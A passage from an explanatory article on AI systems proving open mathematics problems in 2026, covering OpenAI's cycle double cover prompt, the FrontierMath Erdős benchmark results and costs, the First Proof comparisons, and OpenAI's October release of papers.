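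Other agents had to check every candidate proof for specific mistakes, such as counting a closed route that uses the same edge twice as a cycle, or relying on a statement that restates the conjecture. Price and Barreto had done a simpler version of this by hand when they pasted proofs into new chats.

OpenAI's instructions about failure contradict each other. They first allow the model to report "the strongest rigorously proved derivation" it has and the gap that remains, but later forbid it from returning any partial result.

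OpenAI also told the model to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour. The model may have ignored the instruction or counted the combined time of all its agents, since 64 agents can do up to 64 hours of work in an hour. The instruction may still have helped by making the model less likely to give up early.

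The proof's shortness surprised Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton University. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that it mostly combined methods people had already tried. Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. Anyone could also download and run code. Spencer, in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem in one hour*, wrote that this reduced the remaining work from checking every step to checking "the fine print".

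Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that most of the prompt was there to make the model "actually put in the effort". He also suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps people away from a problem, so an easy proof can go unnoticed for decades. This may be true of both #1196 and the cycle double cover conjecture, although the latter had received far more attention.

OpenAI's prompt is only weak evidence about which instructions help, because the company published it without a count of failed runs or results from a shorter version. The prompt also looks like a template. It starts with the heading "Current task statement" and forbids a search for solutions to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", although the conjecture isn't a benchmark. OpenAI had probably used similar wording on other problems and didn't publish those results alongside this one.

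Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography research that July, in which somebody told Claude that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Price's requests for "non-trivial" ideas served much the same purpose.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

To measure how often a model succeeds, researchers have to choose the problems before seeing the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 difficult problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, up to 72 hours of working time and no human guidance. It could use Lean, Python, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but not the internet.

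GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on Bloom's list, #74 for $218 and #126 for $247, and took about 15 hours on each. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, although the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture that summer.

In #126, one takes n different whole numbers, adds every pair, and collects the primes that divide at least one of the sums. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. For a million numbers, the two bounds are about 14 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

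Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the same model more attempts, often with larger budgets. These don't count towards its score, but they show how much the outcome varies from one attempt to the next:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
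| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

These attempts together cost more than $220,000. The model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five problems and failed in all 172 attempts on the other 56. With a given model and budget, many problems seem to be either well within reach or far out of it. Judging by Arb's repeat runs, #1196 fits this pattern. #548 and #571 are in between, and someone who tried either one only once would probably have missed the solution.

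Problem #1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős left, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which different selections of members always have different totals. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n members is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest member is as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

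The proof of #548 is a better comparison with Price's case, because it is short and, like the LYM method, considers things in every possible order. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, if n is at least k. For k = 3 the only tree is two edges that share a point. A graph without this tree has at most n/2 edges, because no two of its edges share a point.

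Suppose that a graph has m edges and does not contain a certain tree with k points. List the points in some order and count the later points that share an edge with the first one. Adding up these counts over all possible orders gives 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge can be used in two directions and the far end can be in any of n − 1 places. GPT-6 Astra proved by induction that this total is at most (k − 2) · n! if the tree is missing. So

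2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2) · n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more edges must contain the tree.

The benchmark probably underestimates what models can do, because it accepts only proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, whose 18-page disproof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Price's answer would have scored nothing as he received it, because it wasn't in Lean and Barreto needed a second AI system to formalize it.

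The list has also become easier. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and OpenAI released many of those solutions together that month.

### Why low scores and many successes are compatible

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao gave several reasons why announced solutions are a poor guide to what AI can do. People report successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and the extent of the solution's overlap with earlier literature. Each of these omissions makes a low success rate hard to see.

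On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had failed to solve. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying "we did try other major problems without success". Price's record also lacks a count of failures, and Arb's runs fill that gap only for #1196.

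In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that three hours of a later ChatGPT Pro model use $100 to $1,000 of computing. At that rate, Price's successful 80-minute run would have used about $45 to $450. This leaves out the failed runs, which could easily have cost more than the successful ones at OpenAI's August figure of up to $2,000 per success.

Price's case is strongest on the question of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom worry that mathematically skilled users may steer a model towards a solution in conversations they don't publish. Price published his conversation, and he didn't know enough about primitive sets to steer the model.

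A model's solution can overlap with the literature to varying degrees, from repeating a published solution, as may have happened with #333, to combining known techniques in a new way, as GPT-5.4 Pro did with #1196.

Another shortcoming, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, is that people rarely give the same problem to different models under the same conditions. Nobody seems to have done this for #1196, and it is getting harder because newer models may have learned the published proof during training.

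### One query or a team of agents

The First Proof project, which tests AI on unpublished research problems, has compared a single model with a more elaborate system. For its third round, in October, the organisers chose ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They subtracted points for wrong answers. Unlike Price's prompt, this penalty gave the systems a reason to leave a problem blank instead of submitting a doubtful answer.

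First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, solved nine for $1,888, so the two additional solutions cost more than $900 each, compared with about $5 each for the first seven. In the previous round, the OpenAI model solved five problems and ProofCouncil solved seven, both at a higher cost.

So on problems of this size, a single query now achieves most of what a harness does, and a harness is worth the money mainly when the query fails. The harness also helped with citations, which the experts found adequate in seven of its ten answers but only four of GPT-6 Astra's. But these problems were easier than most on Bloom's list, since each already had a fairly short solution.

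### October to December 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a little over twice the length of Price's run. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt.

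OpenAI had in effect done what Price and Barreto did with their batches of problems, but on a much larger scale and with a stronger model. This time there was also a count of the attempts, which Leech and colleagues put at about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a result. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems with results as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. That rate is well above the 1–2% in the database of attempts from early 2026, even though OpenAI's list included some of the most important open problems in mathematics.

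Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples. At first, 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published the prompts for only ten of the results. For the rest, "a single prompt" could mean anything from four sentences, like Price's, to several hundred words, like the one for the cycle double cover conjecture.

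At least one of the most important results in the release did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, according to the company. Leech and colleagues take that to mean that it required far more than three hours of computing. The result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which also appears in the published proof of #1196. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, the first time that anyone had excluded zeros from a whole strip.

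OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, took even more. The company announced it in September, and according to Slashdot, a swarm of 10,000 agents produced it at a cost of millions of dollars in computing.

As of December 2026, one prompt to one agent is enough for many open problems, including some that are much harder than #1196. The hardest have taken more computing, more agents or a special procedure. People like Price also no longer have access to the best models. Quanta Magazine reports that until May, Bloom was surprised that most new solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates with public chatbots, not from AI companies. Since then, most of the best-known results have come from models that were available only inside a company at the time.

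Mathematicians are still working through the October papers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes new "alliances" that aim to keep AI in line with the values of human mathematics. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore."
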